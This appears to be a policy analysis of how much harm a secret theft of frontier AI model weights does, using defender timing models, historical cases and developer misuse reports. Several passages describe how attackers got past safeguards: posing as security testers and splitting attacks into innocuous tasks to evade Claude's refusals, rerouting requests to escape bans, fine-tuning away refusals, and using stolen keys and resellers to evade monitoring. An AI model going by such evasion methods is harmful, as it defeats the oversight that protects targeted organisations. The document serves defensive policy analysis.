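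Some measures take only hours once the right people have the information. The Indian company eMudhra generated eight secret keys so badly that anyone could guess them, and one was the number 4. An attacker with such a key could create a certificate that makes a fake website look genuine. The keys had been guessable since April 2025. When a researcher reported them in October 2026, Google's Chrome browser blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Mozilla blocked them in under three, according to Hackaday. The browser makers could have done this at any time in those 18 months if they had known. Public logs show no sign that anyone forged a certificate during that period. Software other than browsers will take much longer to fix.

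The objection therefore applies strongly to repair work, especially in open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers. It applies much less to disconnecting systems, blocking traffic and changing the order of repairs, which don't have to wait for those volunteers. But these measures are hard to sustain. A company can run its pumping stations by hand for a week or two, after which it will want to reconnect them.

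### Planning for a risk instead of a date

A careful defender can allow for the possibility of a theft without hearing of one. Forecasts such as Anthropic's "within 6 to 12 months" concern what other AI companies will develop, and a sensible manager can add some chance that a hostile actor gets there sooner by stealing. On this argument, a secret theft cannot do much additional harm if the manager has already allowed for that chance.

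Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of theft is 5% a month. The chance of no theft after six months is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so there is about a 26% chance that a thief already has the model. After eight months, the chance of no theft falls to about 66%.

The same 800 flaws can show how much defenders gain by assuming a theft from the start. The average exposure is the number of flaws open at each moment times the chance that a theft has already happened, added up over the eight months.

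| Policy | Average exposure (flaw-months) | Average time at emergency pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace throughout, thefts never noticed | about 400 | none |
| Emergency pace from the first day | about 100 | 4 months |
| Ordinary pace until immediate news of a theft, then emergency pace | about 200 | about 3 weeks |

Defenders who assume a theft from the start remove three quarters of the average exposure, but they must go through four months of overtime, hasty testing and interrupted service. Two times out of three, no theft occurs in the eight months, though the work may still be useful if rivals catch up early. Waiting for reliable news of a theft achieves two thirds of that reduction with less than a fifth of the emergency work, because defenders do the work only when somebody has stolen the model.

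Preparing early reduces the harm from secrecy but does not remove it. A defender who works at the emergency pace from the first day loses nothing more when a theft goes unnoticed, because they could not have worked any faster had they known. But they have already endured months of disruption because they lacked that information. Most organisations would probably choose something in between. They could take the easier precautions at once, including the multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs that Anthropic recommends because they do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. They would keep the more disruptive measures for a real emergency, so they would still need to know when it had begun.

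The chance that a theft has already happened also grows every month, even if nothing appears to be wrong. If the risk of theft is 5% a month, that chance is 5% after one month and about 19% after four. Meanwhile, the number of open flaws shrinks. In the example, the chance of theft multiplied by the number of open flaws is largest around the fourth month, so that is a particularly dangerous time for a defender to assume that no theft has happened because none has been detected.

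### FlipIt, a game about acting without notice

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the problem of protecting something when a loss may go unseen. In this game, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any moment to take control, but each move carries a fixed penalty. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average penalty per unit of time.

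Changing a password is a typical defensive move. It locks out anyone who has stolen the old one, even if the defender never knew of the theft, but it is wasted effort if there was no theft. The defender in the game must therefore decide how often a move is worth making without knowing whether a theft has occurred.

The outcome depends heavily on what each move costs. Suppose both players move at regular intervals, starting at a random time, and neither learns anything about the other during the game. When each plays the best reply to the other, the player with the higher cost per move scores zero, because its moves cost as much as the control they gain is worth. If their costs are equal, each controls the resource half the time and both score zero. A defender whose moves cost much less than the attacker's can move so often that the attacker does best to give up.

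A defender who acts on a regular schedule is vulnerable to an attacker who can find out when the defender last acted. If a company changes its passwords on the first of every month, the attacker can steal the new ones on the second and use them for four weeks. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last change then does not help predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned. Information is of no use to a player if it would not change what the player does, and this also applies to defenders who are already working as fast as they can.

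*FlipIt* recommends close monitoring, on the grounds that any feedback about the opponent helps a player. For a defender whose attacker is also learning, this benefit was still a conjecture, with strong evidence but no proof yet. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game's lessons to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys and refreshing virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an administrator can wipe and rebuild.

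The advice for a hospital or a water company is to make defensive moves cheap and then carry them out often, without waiting for evidence of a break-in. Automatically rebuilding servers, for instance, would remove some intruders nobody had noticed. The advice is less useful for expensive moves, such as replacing a scanner or shutting down a plant, which no one can repeat every few weeks as a precaution. The game also fits the networks under attack better than it fits the stolen model, because changing a stolen password makes it useless to the thief, but nothing the developer does after the theft can take the weights back.

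### Estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb

After the Second World War, American intelligence overestimated how long the Soviet Union, which was using stolen secrets, would take to build an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates. In October 1946, CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable, in an estimate that Atomic Archive reproduces. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

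The date the CIA thought most likely was therefore wrong by almost four years. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that this saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Without the spies, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still some two to three years before the CIA's date. On this rough estimate, spying explains between a quarter and a half of the error, and bad forecasting explains the rest.

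The forecasts were wrong mainly because analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. They concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union had too little good ore to move quickly, not knowing that it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals. They also measured Soviet progress against the American timetable, although Soviet scientists had help from published American reports and captured German specialists, and knew for certain that a bomb would work.

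A source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had supplied evidence against the forecast. In January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much was in making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that the calcium could support production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month, decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for that, and kept their estimate. Steury notes that another CIA scientist of the time attributed this to hubris.

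News of the spying might not have corrected the date. The analysts had considered that the Soviet Union might have gained from espionage, and judged that its lack of good ore cancelled any advantage. They still saw no benefit to it from espionage in July 1950, after the Soviet test and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project. Defenders who heard that a state had stolen an AI model could make a similar mistake, and go on trusting their old timetable because they assumed the state lacked the chips to run the model.

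The discovery of the test itself did change American policy. An American aircraft picked up radioactive traces on 3 September, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. The loss of the nuclear monopoly was one reason for NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr writes that the Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its weapons work. They evidently believed that the United States had spare capacity or, in the model's terms, that c was greater than r.

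America also had more time to respond than the 25-day delay in noticing might suggest. By the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs, and it did not produce them in quantity until 1953. A thief with enough chips can put thousands of copies of a stolen model to work without such a build-up, so the same delay in noticing takes up a larger share of the time defenders have to respond.

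### EternalBlue and the WannaCry attack

A stolen hacking tool is a closer comparison than a bomb. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the program EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to SANS (2017), a security training organisation, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The agency told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

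Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting it, and on 12 May criminals used the tool in WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment. News of the theft helped, because it led to a patch two months before the attack. But according to Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials did not make clear publicly how serious the flaw was. Microsoft's customers received the patch without learning that a stranger already had a tool for exploiting the flaw.

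The experience of England's National Health Service (NHS) suggests that secrecy was only part of the problem. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install the patch. EternalBlue was public by the second alert, but many organisations still had not acted when WannaCry arrived two weeks later. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost.

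Nobody at the centre knew who had followed the alerts, because the Department of Health had no formal way of checking. The technology agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but the agency had no power to make them improve. An earlier deadline had also failed. In 2014 the government told trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft was ending support for, by April 2015. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still used it in May 2017. Some were medical devices such as MRI scanners, which only the manufacturer could update.

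The attack prompted the effort that the alerts had not. National and local staff worked overtime through the weekend of 13 and 14 May to prevent a new wave of infections on Monday. NHS England worked with the doctors' technology suppliers to install the patch, and by Sunday evening 44% of practices had it, though some may have installed it before the attack. The NHS began requiring its organisations to confirm that they had taken specific steps. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for Windows XP. So the NHS had reserve capacity, and in the model's terms its emergency pace was well above its ordinary one. Before the attack, it had lacked a signal strong enough to make people use that capacity.

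The emergency measures also caused disruption. Of the 80 affected trusts, 46 were disrupted without being infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late, and staff had to work with pen and paper. The shutdowns also made it harder to receive advice, since the national bodies were sending some of it by email. NHS England ended its emergency response after a week.

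Secrecy explains only part of the harm in this case. It plainly mattered between the theft and the NSA's warning, when Microsoft could not repair a flaw it did not know about and every Windows user was exposed. After the patch and the public leak, much of the remaining harm came from organisations that had been warned and had not acted. Announcing the theft earlier might have done little for them, unless the announcement had come with the checks and demands for confirmation that the NHS introduced after the attack. The model's assumption that defenders switch to the emergency pace on the day they learn of a theft does not hold for an organisation that ignores the news, and an announced theft does nearly as much harm there as a secret one.

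Some defenders were still not ready two years later. In May 2019 the New York Times reported that criminals had used EternalBlue in a ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore's computers. Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) noted that updating Windows was enough to block the tool.

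## What a developer can see and stop through its own service

A hospital that has not installed its security patches may still be safe from an attacker who uses an AI model through the developer's service, because the developer may notice the attack and stop it. This monitoring can protect organisations with weak security, but it does not work against an attacker running a stolen copy of the model.

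### From the first login to the ban

Opening and using an account leaves records, such as payment details, internet addresses and request metadata, that investigators can sometimes trace to a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company traced one set of accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched another to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI.

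Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A block can lead to an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application that a classifier blocked in May 2026. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

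The model itself may refuse. A Russian-speaking operator who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead.

Once a developer is confident it has found misuse, it can ban the accounts, warn the victims, and tell governments and other AI companies what to look for. It can also demand proof of identity from suspicious customers and ban those who don't provide it.

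All these safeguards can become stricter after a model's release, because the developer controls the service that every customer uses. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training a rival model. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API customers from editing the text before that reasoning in a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further measures that US agencies have suggested: varying the answers given to suspected copiers, limiting the depth of the reasoning they see, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them.

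### When someone else runs the weights

Almost none of these controls work against someone who has stolen the weights. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, says that monitoring an API does not affect someone who runs the model independently, and that a thief can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples.

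The other safeguards also fail once the thief has a copy of the model. Classifiers are separate programs that the thief has no reason to install, and there is no account to ban or identity to check. Safeguards that the developer adds after the theft have no effect on the stolen copy. The thief can read the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides from its customers.

The developer can still warn victims and talk to governments. But it learns nothing from this attacker's use of the model, so it has much less to tell them.

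### An espionage campaign that ran on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

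The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Only someone who can look at many requests together can see such a pattern.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November. The company gives no date for the first attack, so it is unclear how long detection took. Some intrusions had succeeded before it stepped in. All these details, including the link to China, are Anthropic's own claims.

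If GTG-1002 had been running a stolen copy of Claude, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the targets would have had to find the intruders themselves. Some might have managed it, since the group relied mostly on common open-source hacking tools.

Some attackers are harder for a target to spot. A suspected Russian espionage group used Claude to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. A company that sells such products would see a new program each time, whereas Anthropic could watch the attackers making it. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft also noticed some of the group's activity, and in July 2026 it published a report on one of the group's methods, which was to hijack hotel WiFi and send malware to the guests.

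### Copying by distillation

Developers have been able to observe far more misuse in the case of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

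Anthropic next accused a much bigger company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter alleging more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic addressed the letter to two US senators on 10 June and put the number of fraudulent accounts at about 25,000, according to Quartz (2026). This campaign was larger than the three from February combined, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

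By September the numbers were larger still. The table gives the totals that Anthropic then alleged.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

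The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who copied fastest. DeepSeek's rate was about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. A developer's view can also be very incomplete. Even if every Alibaba exchange counted in the June letter took place between May and July, more than 120 million others from those months were not in it. Either the campaign accelerated after the letter, or Anthropic had at first missed much of it.

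These allegations come from a company with a commercial interest, but the US government has made the same general charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Because the companies spread their requests across several providers, the agencies want American developers and cloud companies to compare what they see. They also recommend closer monitoring and subtle changes to the answers suspected copiers receive.

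The advisory may not be independent confirmation, since the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data. Its dates also seem inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025.

Watching the copiers gave Anthropic some advance notice of what they were building. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see that the company was targeting coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. API records can therefore help with Toner's second way of lengthening the time to prepare, which is to see a capability coming sooner. A thief who copies the weights once gives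 no such warning through the API.

### When a quiet service misleads

Defenders also learn from misuse reports which attacks people are trying. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. Anthropic's September report lists internet addresses and domain names that attackers used, so network owners can look for them. In the same report, Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that even governments cannot.

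A lack of misuse reports is evidence only about attackers who use the developer's service. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. That would be just as true if a foreign state had been running a stolen copy of Mythos since June, yet an official deciding how urgently to warn water companies could reasonably take it as good news.

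Dangerous work has already moved from Claude to models Anthropic can't monitor. After Anthropic banned the biology platform in May, the operator returned and changed the software to send sensitive requests to more permissive models, adding a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. The chikungunya research continued. Anthropic could follow the change because the operator had Claude write much of the code and the researchers still used Claude to edit their results, but someone with stolen weights could do all of this privately.

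Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Z.ai's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker protections. From Fable's records alone, the campaign would have seemed to be over.

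A calculation with invented numbers shows how much comfort a quiet service should give. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a hostile state is misusing a model through accounts, a 10% chance that it is running a stolen copy, and a 70% chance that it is doing neither. Over three months the developer would catch misuse through accounts 60% of the time, but would never catch the stolen copy. If no report comes, the chance of hostile use is

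(0.20 × 0.4 + 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 20%

The silence has lowered the analyst's estimate from 30% to about 20%. But the chance of a stolen copy has risen slightly, from 10% to about 11%, because a theft would produce silence. An analyst who forgot about theft and assigned the whole 30% to accounts would arrive at about 15%.

Forgetting about theft causes a larger error when monitoring is better. If the developer caught 90% of misuse through accounts, the correct estimate after three quiet months would be about 15%, but an analyst who forgot about theft would estimate 4%.

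Most hospitals and water companies probably do not follow these reports closely enough to draw conclusions from a quiet quarter. Before the September report, Anthropic's last general misuse report had appeared in August 2025, about 13 months earlier. Silence is more likely to mislead government analysts and the developer's own staff, who receive information more often and help decide how quickly to widen access to a model or how strongly to warn about it.

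### The same loss after an open release

A developer loses oversight of its model as completely when the weights are published as when they are stolen, so most of that loss should not be counted as harm from secrecy. If a state uses a secretly stolen model to break into a hospital that a ban from the developer's service would have protected, it could have done the same after an announced theft. In the earlier equation, that break-in counts towards K − N, the harm from losing the lead early.

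After a secret theft, officials still assume, wrongly, that the developer's records cover everyone who has the capability. After an open release, everyone knows that no company monitors the private copies, and security firms can download the model and learn to recognise its use, much as analysts identified the models behind ARTEX. Only the harm caused by the officials' mistake counts towards S − K.

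After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the model and can study what it does, an advantage defenders would not have against a rival's secret model. Engineers can run it on important software to find the flaws that the thief is likely to find. They can also remove the refusals from a test copy to measure the worst it can do, and record the commands it tends to use so that network owners can search for them.

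Some of what a developer does with its own copy of the model helps even if nobody has noticed the theft. Project Glasswing, for example, already used Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did, and a thief can't exploit a flaw once it has been repaired. But the stolen copy becomes less like the developer's over time, as the thief trains it further or connects it to better tools. A developer that doesn't know about the theft also has less reason to use its computing power to study how a particular state might use the model.

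### What monitoring misses

Oversight is worth less if attackers can easily avoid it, and attackers in Anthropic's own cases have done so in several ways. One is to use a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to the service, so that the attacker's requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

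Resellers make bans less effective. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of the ban. That platform also used a service for which Anthropic kept no record of the content, so investigators had less to examine.

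Some dangerous requests are hard to tell apart from useful ones. Anthropic's biology classifier let through most of the work in two cases involving toxins and venoms, because the same research could produce painkillers or other medicines. In other cases the first clue comes from outside the company. Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers already investigating it.

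An article in Just Security argues that companies' technical defences against distillation have not been enough, and recommends sanctions and trade restrictions on the companies responsible.

The value of a developer's oversight depends partly on who can rent the model. Suppose a well-organised group works through stolen accounts for four weeks before the developer closes them, then needs a week to find new ones. The bans stop the group's work for one week in five. Stealing the weights would give the group back only that week, so the developer would lose the ability to block about a fifth of the group's possible working time. For a model on general sale, the loss of oversight may therefore be small.

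The loss is much larger for a model that the developer offers only to vetted partners. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and Anthropic says they all failed. The group also attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Stealing the weights would have given it everything that the restrictions had denied it. Restricted access can fail too, as it did when the private chat group used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April. But defenders most need time to prepare for these models, and the gaps in ordinary account monitoring reduce the loss much less for them.

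A developer that detects an attack too late to prevent it can still warn others. Anthropic stopped the hacktivist only after the break-ins at those 14 organisations, but the investigation revealed a previously undocumented way of taking over WordPress websites, which Anthropic could describe to other site owners. If the hacktivist had used a private copy of the model, those owners would have had to wait until a victim worked out what had happened.

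## Whether a thief who must stay hidden does less harm

The developer can't monitor how a thief uses a private copy, but a thief who wants to keep the theft secret still can't use the model freely, because every attack risks revealing it. There are other reasons to expect less harm from a secret theft than from an open release of the same model. The thief is probably a single state, whereas criminals and novices can also download an open model. The thief needs computing power to run the stolen model, and may have been only months away from building an equal one itself.

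### One holder or many

An open release can give many people a capability within months, as happened with ARTEX. A state that steals a model in secret will usually keep it to itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state does as much damage as 30 criminal groups with the same model, and that an open release equips 500 such groups. The release would then do almost 17 times as much harm as the theft.

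So a covert theft is not generally worse than publishing the weights. But that does not settle how much harm the secrecy does, because no criminals gain the model whether or not defenders know of the theft.

The thief may also lose exclusive control of the model, as the NSA did with its EternalBlue exploit. A state that steals a model may protect its copy from other thieves less well than the developer did. If that copy leaks, it will eventually do the same harm as an open release.

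A state that can steal weights from a leading developer already has skilled hackers, so the model improves its abilities less than it would a novice's. But skilled hackers are scarce. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. A group thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. The group used the backdoor to plant malware in just over 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments. A person controlled each of those intrusions by hand, and the group went undetected for about 14 months.

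The attackers left about 99% of the backdoors unused. They may have been cautious, short of staff, or uninterested in most of the organisations. A stolen model would ease a staff shortage by doing most of the hands-on work, as Anthropic says Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, but the attackers would still need to be cautious.

### What the weights are worth to a state

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists possible motives for theft and considers several of them weak, though he says he wrote the list hastily. A state such as Russia could not profit from renting out the model, because it lacks the chips to match the developer's prices. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

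He also thinks a state is unlikely to publish the weights, because its diplomatic relations would suffer if the world knew it had stolen an American frontier model. The theft would be difficult to deny, because the developer could have trained the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, and would only have to type that phrase into the suspect model to identify it.

The remaining motives mostly involve private use. A state could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, or use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. It can do much of this without revealing the theft, so fear of exposure does little to prevent it.

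Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the developer has a better model. Nevo replied that this matters for economic competition but not much for misuse, since a model that can do something terrible can still do it when a stronger one exists. His reply does not answer Banerjee's point about open models catching up. Once an equally dangerous model is free to download, the thief no longer has an advantage over other attackers, and for a model already on sale that may take only a few months.

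The lead can be longer for a model that the developer has not released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that these models are the most valuable ones to steal. It warns that Chinese hackers could know more about them than American security officials do. In that case, defenders' time to prepare would run out before they knew it had begun, and they would first learn that the capability existed from news of the theft.

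Limited computing power is a weaker obstacle to a thief than it may appear, because running a model costs far less than training it. Nevo compares estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken, with less than half a cent for processing 1,000 tokens on a finished model. Newer models cost more to run, but OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel still produced working exploits for about $1,300 each, and many governments could afford a search like that. A shortage of chips would matter more to a state that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once, which a thief in hiding would avoid anyway.

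### A model of when to strike

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out when an attacker should use a "resource" that may work only once, such as a zero-day, several zero-days together, or a technical trick combined with help from an insider. Using the resource now may reveal it to the target, but if the attacker saves it for a more important occasion, the target may repair the flaw first.

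Two probabilities describe the resource. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. (This is a different S from the harm of a secret theft in the earlier equation.) Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it unused. The attacker knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake later, only how likely different stakes are. The best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. Its value to the attacker, V, is then

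V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor w is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. The first part of the equation covers periods in which the attacker uses the resource, gains something and may keep it for another time. The second covers periods in which the attacker waits. Solving for V gives

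V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose a roll of a die decides the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Let P be 0.8, S 0.4 and w 0.9. An attacker with a threshold of 3 uses the resource on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is 1 − 0.72 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52. The value is 3/0.52, or about 5.77, which is higher than for any other threshold.

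| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain when used | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

Waiting for a six would lose almost half the value, because the target would probably repair the flaw first. The attacker should wait longer if the resource lasts longer, but less if it is stealthier, since the attacker can then expect to use it again. With P at 0.8 and S raised to 0.7, the attacker should act every year, whatever the stakes.

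How often an attacker should act also depends on how much the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that stakes are roughly constant for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers or a terrorist who wants to cause harm, so they should attack as soon as they can and for as long as they can. For states, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the other numbers stay as in the table, the attacker should wait for a stake of at least 8, and so act in half of all years instead of two thirds.

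### Why stolen weights favour early use

Suppose rivals have a one-in-five chance each month of publishing a model equal to the stolen one, so that the thief's advantage lasts about five months on average. Its persistence, the chance that it survives a given period, is then 0.8 over a month but only 0.8¹², or about 0.07, over a year. In Axelrod and Iliev's example of the effect of persistence, an attacker whose resource is this unlikely to last should use it at once, even for small gains.

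Stolen weights are also likely to have more stealth than a single exploit. A company that discovers an intrusion may learn which flaw the intruder used, but it usually won't learn which AI model found the flaw, so the theft can stay secret even after the attack is exposed. If the theft is discovered, the thief still has the weights, whereas an exploit stops working on every machine that installs the patch.

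Fear of exposure can still make a thief act less often. Axelrod and Iliev include political damage and increased vigilance in the gain from each use, and these could be large for a state caught with stolen weights. The developer would also tighten its security, which could prevent the theft of its next model, although Banerjee would not be surprised if attackers had many chances. If P is 0.8, S is 0.7 and w is 0.9, and each use carries a 10% risk of exposure that would lose the thief 30 points, the expected loss is 3 points per use. The best threshold then rises from 1 to 4, so the thief should act half the time instead of always.

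It is hard to know how much a particular government fears exposure. Axelrod and Iliev observe that vigilant targets often discovered the Chinese army's cyber espionage, but that it continued because many other targets had poor defences. Governments routinely deny spying, and other governments expect them to. Being caught with an American company's most dangerous model might be more serious than being caught with another company's emails, but no government has yet been publicly caught with such a model.

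The exploits that a thief finds with the model also lose value, because defenders who search with the same model, as Mozilla did, will find and fix some of the same flaws. This gives the thief a reason to use its exploits soon. Without those searches, an unused exploit would last a long time at the rate in a study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, where other researchers independently found only about 3% to 5% of browser flaws within three years.

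### Work that leaves no trace

A thief can be cautious about attacking and still use the model heavily. Searching for zero-days requires only copies of the software that targets use, and the thief can buy or download most of these. Nothing happens on a target's network until the thief uses an exploit.

| Use of the stolen model | Where the work happens | What a defender could see |
|---|---|---|
| Searching software for flaws | The thief's own machines | Nothing |
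| Building exploits and rehearsing attacks | Copies of the target's systems | Nothing |
| Rewriting malware to evade security products | The thief's own machines | Nothing until the thief uses it |
| Training the thief's own models on the stolen model's answers | The thief's own machines | Perhaps an unexpected improvement, if it releases a model |
| Reading large volumes of stolen documents | The thief's own machines | Nothing new, though taking the documents may have left traces |
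| Breaking into networks and moving through them | The target's network | Logins, commands and network traffic |
| Damaging equipment or deleting data | The target's network | The damage, though perhaps not its cause |

Even sabotage can be hard to recognise. The computer worm Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by speeding them up in short bursts while making the control panel show normal readings. Nobody detected it for 17 months.

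The earlier calculation about 800 unfixed flaws changes if the thief prepares secretly and then attacks once, because only the flaws still open on the day of the attack matter. Defenders still fix 100 flaws a month ordinarily and 200 a month once they know of the theft.

| Months from theft to attack | Open flaws after a secret theft | Open flaws after an announced theft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
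| 0 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 6 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

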